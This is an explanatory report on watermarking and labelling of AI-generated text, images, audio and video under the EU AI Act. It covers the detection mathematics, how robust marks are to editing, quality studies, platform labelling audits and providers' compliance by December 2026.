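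Detectors can also score a text with a weighted average instead of a plain one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes Google's version, which gives later rounds of the tournament less influence because they carry less evidence than early ones. The gain may be small, since *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the two averages perform similarly.

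Google also offers a detector based on a trained neural network. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids this approach for legal reasons and instead uses a score with a known statistical distribution. A false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, according to the paper, so anyone who uses a detector as evidence needs to control the false positive rate.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. Let C be the chance that two independent draws of the next token give the same result. C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, so if there are only two, equally likely, C = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

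Consider a single match in the first round. With probability C, both competitors are the same token, the match changes nothing, and the winner has a score of 1 half the time. With probability 1 − C, the competitors differ. The winner then has a score of 0 only if both competitors do, which happens a quarter of the time, so it has a score of 1 in three cases out of four. Together:

C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

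The excess over one half, (1 − C)/4, is the first-layer signal. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) starts from this formula, taken from Google's analysis, to develop a theory of how much editing a mark can survive.

| The model's options for the next token | C | First-layer signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.50 | 0.125 |
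| One token at 95%, another at 5% | 0.905 | 0.024 |
| One certain token | 1 | 0 |

The length of text needed to detect a watermark grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength. If every choice in a text were between two options with odds of 95 to 5, the text would have to be about 28 times as long as one in which the odds were always 50 to 50.

Computer code is often predictable. In many places only one symbol or name will make the program run, so the watermarking key can't affect the choice. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, though comments and arbitrary names leave some room for it. Short factual answers have the same problem. The problem may grow as models improve, since Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger or more advanced models.

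Adding rounds helps only up to a point, because each round uses up some of the variety among the candidates and leaves less for the next. Thirty rounds therefore give less than thirty times the signal of the first. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) offers a proof that the signal per layer declines in this way for all existing layered watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities on average.

### A worked example

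The model of Delbianco and colleagues makes it possible to calculate what light editing does to a mark. Take a text in which C is 0.5 throughout, a key that looks back four tokens, and a detector that may raise a false alarm on at most 1% of unmarked texts. To guarantee this limit for a text of n tokens, the average score must exceed 0.5 by more than:

√(ln(1/0.01) ÷ 2n)

For 200 tokens, the length above which the Code requires a watermark in free-form text, this comes to about 0.107. The average signal in unedited text is higher, at (1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125, but individual texts vary, and about 70% would pass under the model's assumptions.

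If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, some scores lose their link to the key. The score at each position depends on that token and the four before it, and it stays linked to the key only if all five are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the average signal falls to 0.125 × 0.59, or about 0.074, which is below the threshold. The threshold is lower for longer texts and falls to 0.074 at about 420 tokens.

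| | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| Threshold at 200 tokens | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Share of 200-token texts that pass | About 70% | About 17% |
| Length at which the average text passes | About 150 tokens | About 420 tokens |
| Length that guarantees at most 5% missed | About 480 tokens | About 1,380 tokens |

If 59% of the scores survive, the evidence falls to about 35% (the square of 0.59), because the detector has no way to identify the surviving scores and averages them with the damaged ones. Treating the edited text as an intact one 59% as long underestimates this loss and wrongly suggests that 250 tokens would be enough. In their simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that this shortcut roughly doubles the amount of editing a watermark appears to tolerate. For a text of 4,000 tokens, a provider using it would promise that the mark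 survives the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit was 20%.

The calculation assumes that:

- the editor replaces each token independently and with the same probability
- the editor does not know the key
- the number of tokens and the boundaries between them stay the same
- a score loses its whole signal if any of its five tokens changes
- the scores at different positions are statistically independent.

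The first assumption matters because people often rewrite only one passage. If the 20 replaced tokens in a 200-token text were adjacent, they would damage at most 24 scores instead of about 82. The average signal would then be about 0.110, just above the threshold. The model does not cover other changes, such as insertions, deletions, paraphrases and translations.

The example also uses a single round and a cautious formula for the threshold. A common approximation gives 0.082 instead of 0.107 at 200 tokens, and with that approximation the average edited text would pass the threshold at about 250 tokens. The figures illustrate how length, predictability and editing interact, but they do not predict how well Gemini's or Claude's detector performs.

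### Whether the watermark affects quality

The Gemini ratings that Anthropic cited in August come from a test Google ran on live users before it introduced the watermark. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the ratings of about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

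Dathathri and colleagues also asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. The raters showed no significant preference on any of five criteria, including correctness and helpfulness. These results from 2024 are good evidence that ordinary users did not notice the watermark. The Gemini comparison did not test how often a detector would find the watermark.

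In 2026 Nemecek and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used Google's public code, so others can repeat the comparison. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark and twice without. The watermarked answer and one unwatermarked answer started from the same random seed. The other unwatermarked answer started from a different seed, to show how much answers vary by chance. The researchers decided in advance which differences they would treat as negligible.

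The watermark stayed within those limits on prose. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. In a blind comparison, a language model chose the watermarked answer 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, counting ties as half.

The results on code were less uniform. The models wrote ten programs for each of 364 problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. That 3.1-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, and its margin of error extends just past the researchers' five-point limit. The Llama results therefore give modest support to the fear that watermarking necessarily damages code, while the Gemma results give none.

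### How often detectors find the mark

In the same experiment, the results for detection were weaker. Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, then counted how many watermarked texts it found. OpenAI used the same 1% target for the detection rates it published for its own method, textGrain, and Rijo reports those rates for passages about psychology.

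| Watermark and text | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, prose from Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, prose from Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain, psychology passages from OpenAI | About 80% | About 95% |

The table does not establish that textGrain is twice as good, because the texts and models differ and Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average instead of the trained detector that Google also provides. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison. In all three cases, detection improves markedly between 200 and 400 tokens, as the theory predicts.

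Detection depends on the subject of the text as well as its length. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Nemecek and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, where 50% is chance. For code, the figure was 55% on Gemma and 57% on Llama, compared with 78% and 82% for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. The marking duty does not cover source code, but tables, formulas and brief factual answers give the model similarly little choice in what to write.

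Evidence is mixed on whether watermarking works equally well across languages. Google's researchers reported that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in eleven languages that found uneven quality and detectability. No company has published detection rates by language for a product in use, which is a serious omission because the EU has 24 official languages.

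### What editing does to detection

Editing lowers these rates quickly. OpenAI's detector found only 17% of marks after a quarter of the words had changed. In the model behind the worked example, replacing a quarter of the tokens leaves about 24% of the signal, so a steep fall is to be expected. However, the two figures measure different things, and textGrain may depend on a different number of preceding words than the model does.

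Delbianco and colleagues examined the effect in more detail with a simulation, not a real language model. Their program drew tokens from artificial probability distributions, marked them with a one-round tournament that looked back four tokens, and then replaced some at random.

Their detector compares a text's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked examples, then gives one of three answers. If the score is unusually high for unmarked text but normal for marked text, the detector reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If the score is unusually low for marked text but normal for unmarked text, it reports that the evidence does not support one. If the score fits both groups or neither, the result is inconclusive. The researchers considered a false attribution the more serious error, so they allowed the detector to wrongly attribute a watermark to 1% of unmarked texts and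 to wrongly rule one out in 10% of marked texts.

With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector recognised 23.9% of marked texts at 200 tokens and gave no verdict on about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it recognised 89.9%. In another test, on texts of 1,600 tokens, it recognised 87.7% without editing and 3.3% after a program replaced 40% of the tokens. For nearly all the texts it no longer recognised, it gave no verdict rather than a wrong one. It never found a watermark in more than 1.7% of unmarked texts.

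This caution depends on setting up the detector with suitable examples. When the researchers set it up with unedited texts and then tested it on marked texts with 15% of tokens replaced, it wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of them. A provider that tests only fresh output from its own chatbot could make the same mistake, because the texts people want to check have often been edited.

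The simulation is better evidence for the mathematics of random replacement than for real-world performance, because it used artificial text that lacks the structure of natural language and did not test paraphrase or translation. It still gives good reason not to read the Code's 200-token rule as a promise that a detector will recognise every text of that length. Delbianco and colleagues conclude that a duty to mark is "not a warranty of detectability".

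### What the impossibility results prove

Two theorems often come up in arguments that watermarking is futile. In the first, published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand every efficient attacker if attackers have suitable means of altering a text and of judging whether it is still as good as before. A provider therefore cannot truthfully promise that nobody can ever remove its text watermark without reducing quality.

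The theorem does not show that an ordinary user can easily remove a watermark, or that tidying up a few sentences erases it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the theorem limits the claim that watermarks are inescapable but does not support the claim that they are useless. It also does not make compliance with Article 50(2) impossible, because the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

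The second theorem, from Sadasivan and colleagues, concerns any detector that has to separate human from machine text. Let d measure how far the two kinds of text differ statistically, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one is at most:

1/2 + d − d²/2

The limit is 87.5% if d is 0.5, but falls to 59.5%, not much better than a coin toss, if d is 0.1. So even the best detector of writing style must get worse as machines write more like people.

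The formula sets a ceiling but does not give the size of d for any real model. A watermark can raise the ceiling because it creates a difference that the key holder can measure even when the style is perfectly human. The theorem becomes relevant to watermarks when editing reduces that difference, or when the provider keeps the mark weak to protect quality. Delbianco and colleagues conclude from both theorems that providers should state which texts and changes they tested.

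### What a result says about the author

A positive result means that a text contains more of the key's preferred tokens than chance would normally produce. The provider's model probably chose many of the words, but Anthropic says its watermark cannot show whether the model wrote a text or heavily edited it. A longer human text can also contain a mark if it quotes a chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks of this kind are vulnerable to forgery.

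A positive result can also be a coincidence, and this is more likely when few of the texts checked are marked. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essay answers of 200 tokens each, 100 of which carry a watermark. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector would find 39 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one flag in five would be false. If only 10 answers carried the watermark, it would find about 4 and wrongly flag about 10.

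Anthropic writes that if a text matches the watermark pattern, one can assign a probability that Claude generated it. A detection score alone is not enough to calculate that probability, which also depends on what share of the texts being checked are marked. Delbianco and colleagues would forbid detectors from presenting a score as the probability that AI wrote a text.

Checking a text with several detectors increases the risk of wrongly flagging human writing. This will matter more if the Code's interoperability rule leads to tools that query many companies' detectors at once. If twenty detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag about 18% of human texts. A tool that combined them would need a stricter threshold for each detector.

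A negative result is even weaker evidence that a human wrote the text. In the university example, 61 of the 952 answers that passed the check would be AI-written, with a watermark that the detector missed. Others might come from another company's model, whose mark needs a different key, or from an open-weight model with no mark at all. Anthropic also warns that text from Claude may lack a detectable mark if the model produced it before the company added watermarking to that model. For six of its older models, the mark may also be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are.

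### Tests that would settle the matter

Even establishing that a product uses a watermark is hard without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do this for Claude in September. The model was asked to write a sentence containing a number and end it with one of several words, such as fruit names. If a watermark is active, changing the digits just before the choice should change which fruit the model tends to choose.

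The established version of this test detected no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic said that it watermarked the model. An experiment on an open-weight model suggested one possible reason. If the software treats words in the user's prompt as already seen, it leaves them unmarked when the model repeats them. The test relies on those repeated words, so it misses the watermark even though the watermark works normally elsewhere.

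In a redesigned test, Fable's preference varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit of a long number. The preferences of two Claude models that had no watermark at the time varied by 7 and 12 points. But the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others.

In November, after Anthropic had listed the two comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked, Sonnet 5 showed a variation of 47 points in a very similar pattern and refused no requests. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation. Meanwhile, an open-weight model without a watermark had shown a variation of 59 points. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but concludes that only Anthropic's detector can determine whether a given response is watermarked.

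Independent researchers who obtain access to that detector could answer most of the open questions with texts whose origin they know for certain.

They would first measure both kinds of error on unedited text. For this they would need fresh output from each model on sale, in several languages, subjects and lengths, mixed with human writing and text from other companies' models. The human sample has to be large, because even if a detector flags none of 300 independent human texts, that is only just enough to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

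Researchers should then put the same texts through the ordinary changes that the Code lists and report results for each type and amount of change. A separate set should contain human writing that the model has proofread, shortened or translated. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts, although these texts are common in offices and universities and likely to cause disputes. Researchers should set the threshold before seeing the results, since otherwise they could choose one that makes the detector look better than it is.

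Researchers could determine how watermarking affects quality, and whether a high score comes from the watermark, if companies released the paired outputs that Nemecek and colleagues want. How well researchers can evaluate detection also depends on what the tool reports. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so researchers can count errors at the company's chosen threshold but cannot find out whether another threshold would catch more marked texts without wrongly flagging more human-written ones.

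## Do marks on images, audio and video last, and do people see them?

The Code of Practice requires most images to carry both a watermark and signed metadata. A good watermark survives most ordinary sharing, but the metadata often disappears at the first upload. Platforms rely heavily on metadata to decide what to label, so people may see an AI-generated image without a label even though a detector could still identify it.

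### One image from ChatGPT to the feed

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, followed files from ten popular AI tools onto Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. One file was a picture ChatGPT made when they asked it for a hyperrealistic image of a person walking down the street. It contained signed metadata in the C2PA format and Google's invisible image watermark, SynthID. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

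On 21 September, the researchers uploaded the original file to three of the platforms (YouTube took only videos), so both marks reached each one. In everyday use, the metadata may be lost before the upload. Screenshots do not carry it, and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata.

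After 24 hours, Instagram and X had labelled the ChatGPT picture. TikTok had not, although it says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content.

The researchers then downloaded their posts wherever a platform allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors use had survived. Someone who saves the picture from X and posts it on another network therefore probably uploads it with a watermark but no signed metadata. If the second network checks only metadata, it has no basis for labelling the picture. TikTok reduces this problem by adding its own signed metadata to the files it labels, but it had not labelled the ChatGPT picture.

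A surviving watermark makes up for lost metadata only if someone checks for it. TikTok and YouTube name C2PA metadata among the signals they use, Instagram refers generally to industry-standard signals, and X does not describe its method. Checking every upload for every company's watermark would be much more work, and the Code does not require watermark detectors to work across companies until February 2027.

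### How well image watermarks survive editing

The most detailed measurements come from Google's *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of two neural networks. An encoder adds the watermark by slightly changing a finished image. During training, software randomly alters the watermarked image, for example by cropping or compressing it, and a decoder learns to tell watermarked images from unmarked ones despite these changes. A limit on how much the encoder may change the image keeps the watermark invisible. A looser limit would make the watermark easier for the decoder to detect, but also easier for people to see.

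Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to other companies, against seven other watermarks, including published methods from Adobe, Microsoft and Meta. They applied 30 common edits to 10,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, first at random strengths and then at the greatest strength they considered reasonable. They set each detector to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the strongest edits. The table shows how many watermarked images each detector found.

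| Edit | SynthID-O | Range of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95–100% |
| Lower image quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 90–100% |
| Changes of geometry, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 25–84% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 22–96% |
| Several edits combined, at greatest strength | 98.06% | 4–56% |

All eight watermarks were almost perfectly detectable in untouched images, and most withstood reductions in image quality well. They differed more in how well they withstood geometric changes, such as cropping, and combinations of edits. The Code's requirement to use a watermark therefore does little to ensure that the mark will last, since a provider could choose a method that fails after a common crop. StegaStamp withstood noise and compression as well as its rival SynthID-O, but human raters found more flaws in its images than in those of any other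 method.

The watermark's developer produced these results using simulated edits. Gowal and colleagues give no comparable figures for the version in Google's own products. A platform that checked every post at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million genuine photographs.

Independent tests are smaller and less favourable. In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's image model, and checked them with Meta's public detector, which looks for a watermark called Content Seal. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to the agency's report on GDN Online. With a sample of 40, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that Meta replied that the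 tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Many people crop pictures that much to fit a phone screen or cut out a bystander.

Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the detectors that large AI companies had made public by August 2026. Only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator.

There is less independent evidence on SynthID. The September upload test showed that it survived processing by real platforms, but only a handful of the files carried it. EBU Spotlight saw the detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. A fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed kept its watermark through several rounds of sharing on Reddit and X, partly as screenshots. The fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark on 8 July 2026, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*.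 One success does not establish a detection rate, since there is no such story to report when a fake has lost its watermark.

A surviving watermark is also little use if the detector reports it wrongly. Most people check for SynthID by asking Google's chatbot Gemini. In January 2026, The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) described contradictory answers about a single picture of a crying activist that the White House had posted. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when users checked several files in one conversation, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the others. Google said it had fixed the fault by 16 July. Neither incident shows that the watermark itself failed, but a user would still have received a wrong answer.

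### Video and audio

Signed metadata in videos gets lost in the same way. Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it contained C2PA metadata and posted it on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was artificial, in a description they had to click to open.

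Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded another Sora video eleven months later. This time Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok and YouTube did not. The file had C2PA metadata, but the researchers found no SynthID watermark. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it embedded its own invisible mark in Sora videos, but only its staff could check for it, and its public detector did not accept videos. Once a platform had removed the metadata, outsiders had no official way to trace such a clip. All four platforms labelled a video from Google's Gemini that had C2PA metadata, SynthID and a visible watermark.

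Each comparison involves only one or two files, too few to establish which platform is better. But they show that whether a label appears depends on the combination of generator and platform.

Audio poses an added difficulty because people often hear it as part of a video. If someone clones a politician's voice and lays the recording over genuine footage, the editing software creates a new file, which may not include any metadata from the sound file. A watermark in the sound could survive, but a platform would have to check the soundtrack as well as the pictures. Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's detectors all accept audio, according to EBU Spotlight, but there appear to be no independent error rates for audio marks after compression or re-uploading. Gowal and colleagues think their lessons about running a watermarking system apply to audio, but they tested only images.

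Platform audits also give little information about sound. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, only YouTube has a label that specifically mentions synthetic audio, and the researchers left those labels out of their count.

### How often platforms label AI content

Besides running the upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined how much of the AI content already circulating had a label. At the end of August 2026 they opened new accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks for society, such as "war", "police", "migrants" and "trump", and five to AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They collected 150 posts per keyword and platform, then removed duplicates, posts with several pictures or videos, and anything from before 25 August 2023, when the EU's rules on systemic risks began to apply to large platforms. This left 10,722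 posts.

The table combines their results for each platform. The second column comes from the upload test, in which every file was AI-generated. The third and fourth show what share of all posts found in the searches had an AI label, whether or not the posts were AI-generated.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
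|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5% | 33% | 82% |

X's figure of 1% could mean that X labels little of its AI content or that the searches on X returned little AI content. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, with 100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords on each platform. Three of them judged the first 50 posts together, and two judged each of the rest. They used the Commission's July Guidelines to decide what counted as a deepfake and took the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills. The pairs agreed on whether a post contained a deepfake 84% of the time and resolved the other cases by discussion.

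The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the risk-keyword posts. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels, including labels added by creators. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also did a broader count that included other AI-generated or computer-rendered posts and accepted visible notices inside the picture as well as platform labels. In that count, between 20% and 50% of the risk-keyword material had a disclosure, depending on the platform.

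The 33% figure is uncertain, since the plausible range for a simple random sample of 43 would be about 20% to 48%. The numbers for individual platforms are too small to rank them. The researchers classed a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had a platform's AI label. So 75 is probably an undercount of the deepfakes, but the labelling rate could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how often platforms label fakes that people cannot recognise.

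The study also excluded content that platforms had already removed, and its keywords do not represent everything people post. It took place during the transition period, so the results describe labelling before the marking duty applied to most generators.

The upload test avoids the problem of recognising fakes, but it covers only 17 files from a single account on each platform. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Without two files from the company Luma that had only a visible watermark, they labelled 34 of 52, or 65%, so missing machine-readable marks explain little of the failure to label. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway, but none from Adobe or the editing app CapCut, although all these files carried valid C2PA metadata.

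Earlier audits found lower rates. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 (33%). In March 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Incompatible metadata explains part of these gaps. The IPTC notes that Meta's generator used an ordinary IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA. Instagram apparently checked only the IPTC field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex version. A correctly marked image could therefore still appear without a label. The IPTC recommends that generators use both formats.

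Instagram's rise from 14% in March to 82% in September suggests that it had begun to recognise more of these signals. However, the two tests used different tools and files, and six of Instagram's 14 labels in September seem to have appeared only in the description. In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos with significant AI use, even if the creator had not disclosed it. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reports that creators can dispute those labels unless the video comes from one of YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata confirming that AI generated all of it. In the sample of 10,722 posts, YouTube uploads from the third quarter of 2026 were much more likely to have labels than earlier ones.

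### Who has to show the mark

Even with better marking technology, the AI Act would not always require someone to tell viewers that a picture is AI-generated. Suppose someone generates a realistic picture of a minister being arrested and posts it for fun. The generator's provider must mark the file, but the person who posts it need not label it as a deepfake, because the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The platform is neither the provider nor the deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to check for the mark, preserve it or show viewers a notice.

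This gap may affect much of what people post on social media. With an earlier deadline, more files would have carried marks, but platforms could still have ignored the marks.

Platforms do have separate duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including the four in the study, must assess and reduce systemic risks, for instance to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" as one possible measure for generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic. The provision applies regardless of who made the content or which technology they used, so it also covers the private individual's picture of the minister.

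The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that very large platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users reshare the content. Under the 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, signatories such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube commit to detecting manipulative AI content and warning users about it. Platforms must also enforce their own terms, and all but X require creators to disclose at least some realistic AI content, though Instagram's requirement does not cover images.

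The DSA nevertheless gives platforms considerable choice in how they reduce risk. Instead of labelling content, a platform may remove it or show it to fewer people, as long as its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. This flexibility is useful because a label would be a weak response to a sexual deepfake, and automatically labelling unmarked content could present genuine photographs as fake. But the law does not expressly require platforms to use a provider's intact mark, and its systemic-risk rules do not cover smaller platforms.

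Outsiders also struggle to check what platforms do. The DSA requires platforms to report moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter it for labelling decisions. The researchers do not accuse any platform of breaking the law, because they cannot see its internal systems or discussions with regulators.

A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available", the Washington Post reports. An equivalent EU rule would give viewers a visible sign of the provider's mark, but only if the mark was still in the file when it was uploaded.

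### What would show that marking informs people

Labelling rates cannot show whether marking informs the public, because people must also notice and understand the labels. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that governments could support independent assessments of whether marking works. Such an assessment would have to cover every step from the generator to the viewer.

Researchers could start by repeating the September upload test with many more files. These should be made with the same tools before and after 2 December, and include screenshots, cropped copies and downloads from other platforms as well as originals. Adding genuine photographs would show how often platforms label real content as artificial. Comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same file would show whether the provider's mark caused the label. A platform may use other evidence, since Instagram and YouTube each labelled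 a Luma file that had no machine-readable mark.

Platforms would have to supply data on how many people saw AI-generated posts with a label, how many saw them without one, and whether the label was on the picture or hidden in the description. A count of labelled posts is not enough, because one unlabelled video can reach more people than thousands of labelled ones.

Randomised experiments in realistic feeds could test whether the labels help. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI-generated content. Other studies found that labels can make people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. The experiments should therefore measure whether people believe labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and genuine posts.

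Whether labelling reduces overall belief in deepfakes could depend on how it affects belief in the unlabelled ones. Suppose one-third of deepfakes have labels, as in the risk-keyword sample, and all receive equal attention. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 30 percentage points, but seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 15 points, the effects cancel out because there are twice as many unlabelled fakes. If two-thirds had labels, belief in each unlabelled fake would have to rise by 60 points to cancel the same 30-point reduction.

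Journalists can also use marks to inform people, as the McConnell case showed. To measure that benefit, researchers could record how often a mark settled a fact-check, how much time it saved, and how many people who saw the fake also saw the correction.

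## What providers did by December and who can penalise them

In early 2025, most widely used image generators lacked adequate machine-readable marking. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, published that March by three researchers at Maastricht University, examined 50 such systems and found adequate marking in 19 (38%).

This figure is a baseline, not a measure of compliance, because the duty to mark was more than a year away. The researchers also found that only 8% of the generators labelled deepfakes, but they looked for a visible notice in the picture, which Article 50(2) does not require.

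They attributed the low rate of marking to conflicting incentives. Customers often want pictures with no trace of AI. But marks help developers avoid training on AI-generated material, which can make models worse, and help companies that also run social networks limit the spread of risky content. Before August 2026, each company could weigh these interests for itself.

No one appears to have repeated the audit after August or December 2026, although the Maastricht researchers published their detection software for others to use. The closest substitute is the September upload test by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, which used files from ten popular tools. Two files from Luma had only a visible watermark, which was still lawful if the system was on the market before August. But the test was designed to study platforms and provides little evidence about less popular generators. Most of the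 evidence on compliance therefore comes from the companies themselves.

### Anthropic's older models

In August, Anthropic promised watermarks for Claude models launched on or after 2 August. United Nations University noted at the time that older models were not yet covered.

The law's transition period covers systems, but Anthropic applied the cut-off to models. It therefore committed to watermarking a new model's text from the first day, even in the Claude app, which had been on the market for years and arguably had until December to comply.

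Two versions of Anthropic's help page show how it then dealt with the older models. In mid-November, Anthropic listed 18 models. Fourteen had all three forms of marking: text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and signed metadata in files. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had only one of the three. By 3 December, Anthropic listed all three for those four models and had added a text watermark to Opus 3, a much older model missing from the November list.

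Anthropic also widened its warning that changed randomness settings can make the watermark unreliable, from Sonnet 4.6 alone in November to six older models in December. This is partly because a model at the lowest randomness setting always picks the most probable token, so the secret key cannot affect the choice. A company that sells a chatbot built on one of these models is the provider of that chatbot, so if it has changed the settings, it cannot assume that Anthropic's watermark makes it compliant.

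Anthropic attaches signed metadata to files such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check it with a free tool. Anthropic describes no watermark for images, although the Code of Practice generally requires both metadata and a watermark. If Claude saves a chart as a PNG, a screenshot of the chart would probably carry no mark.

On 3 December, a day after the transition period ended, the help page still described marking for existing models as "in progress". The phrase may have been out of date, since every model on the list had a text watermark by then. It could also have referred to the settings problem or to products and file types that Anthropic did not yet support.

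### OpenAI's different dates for images, audio and text

OpenAI introduced marking one type of content at a time. It has attached signed metadata to images since 2024, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) recorded no watermark in them in late 2025. OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026. On 31 July, two days before the marking duty began, it extended SynthID to audio and opened its public verification tool to audio files, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The announcement does not mention signed metadata for audio, which the Code also requires.

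Text was the last type of content that OpenAI watermarked. In early September, OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, listed watermarks for images and audio but not for text. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark called textGrain and described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Developers building on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on immediately. Rijo reported that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would be watermarked in the EU within weeks.

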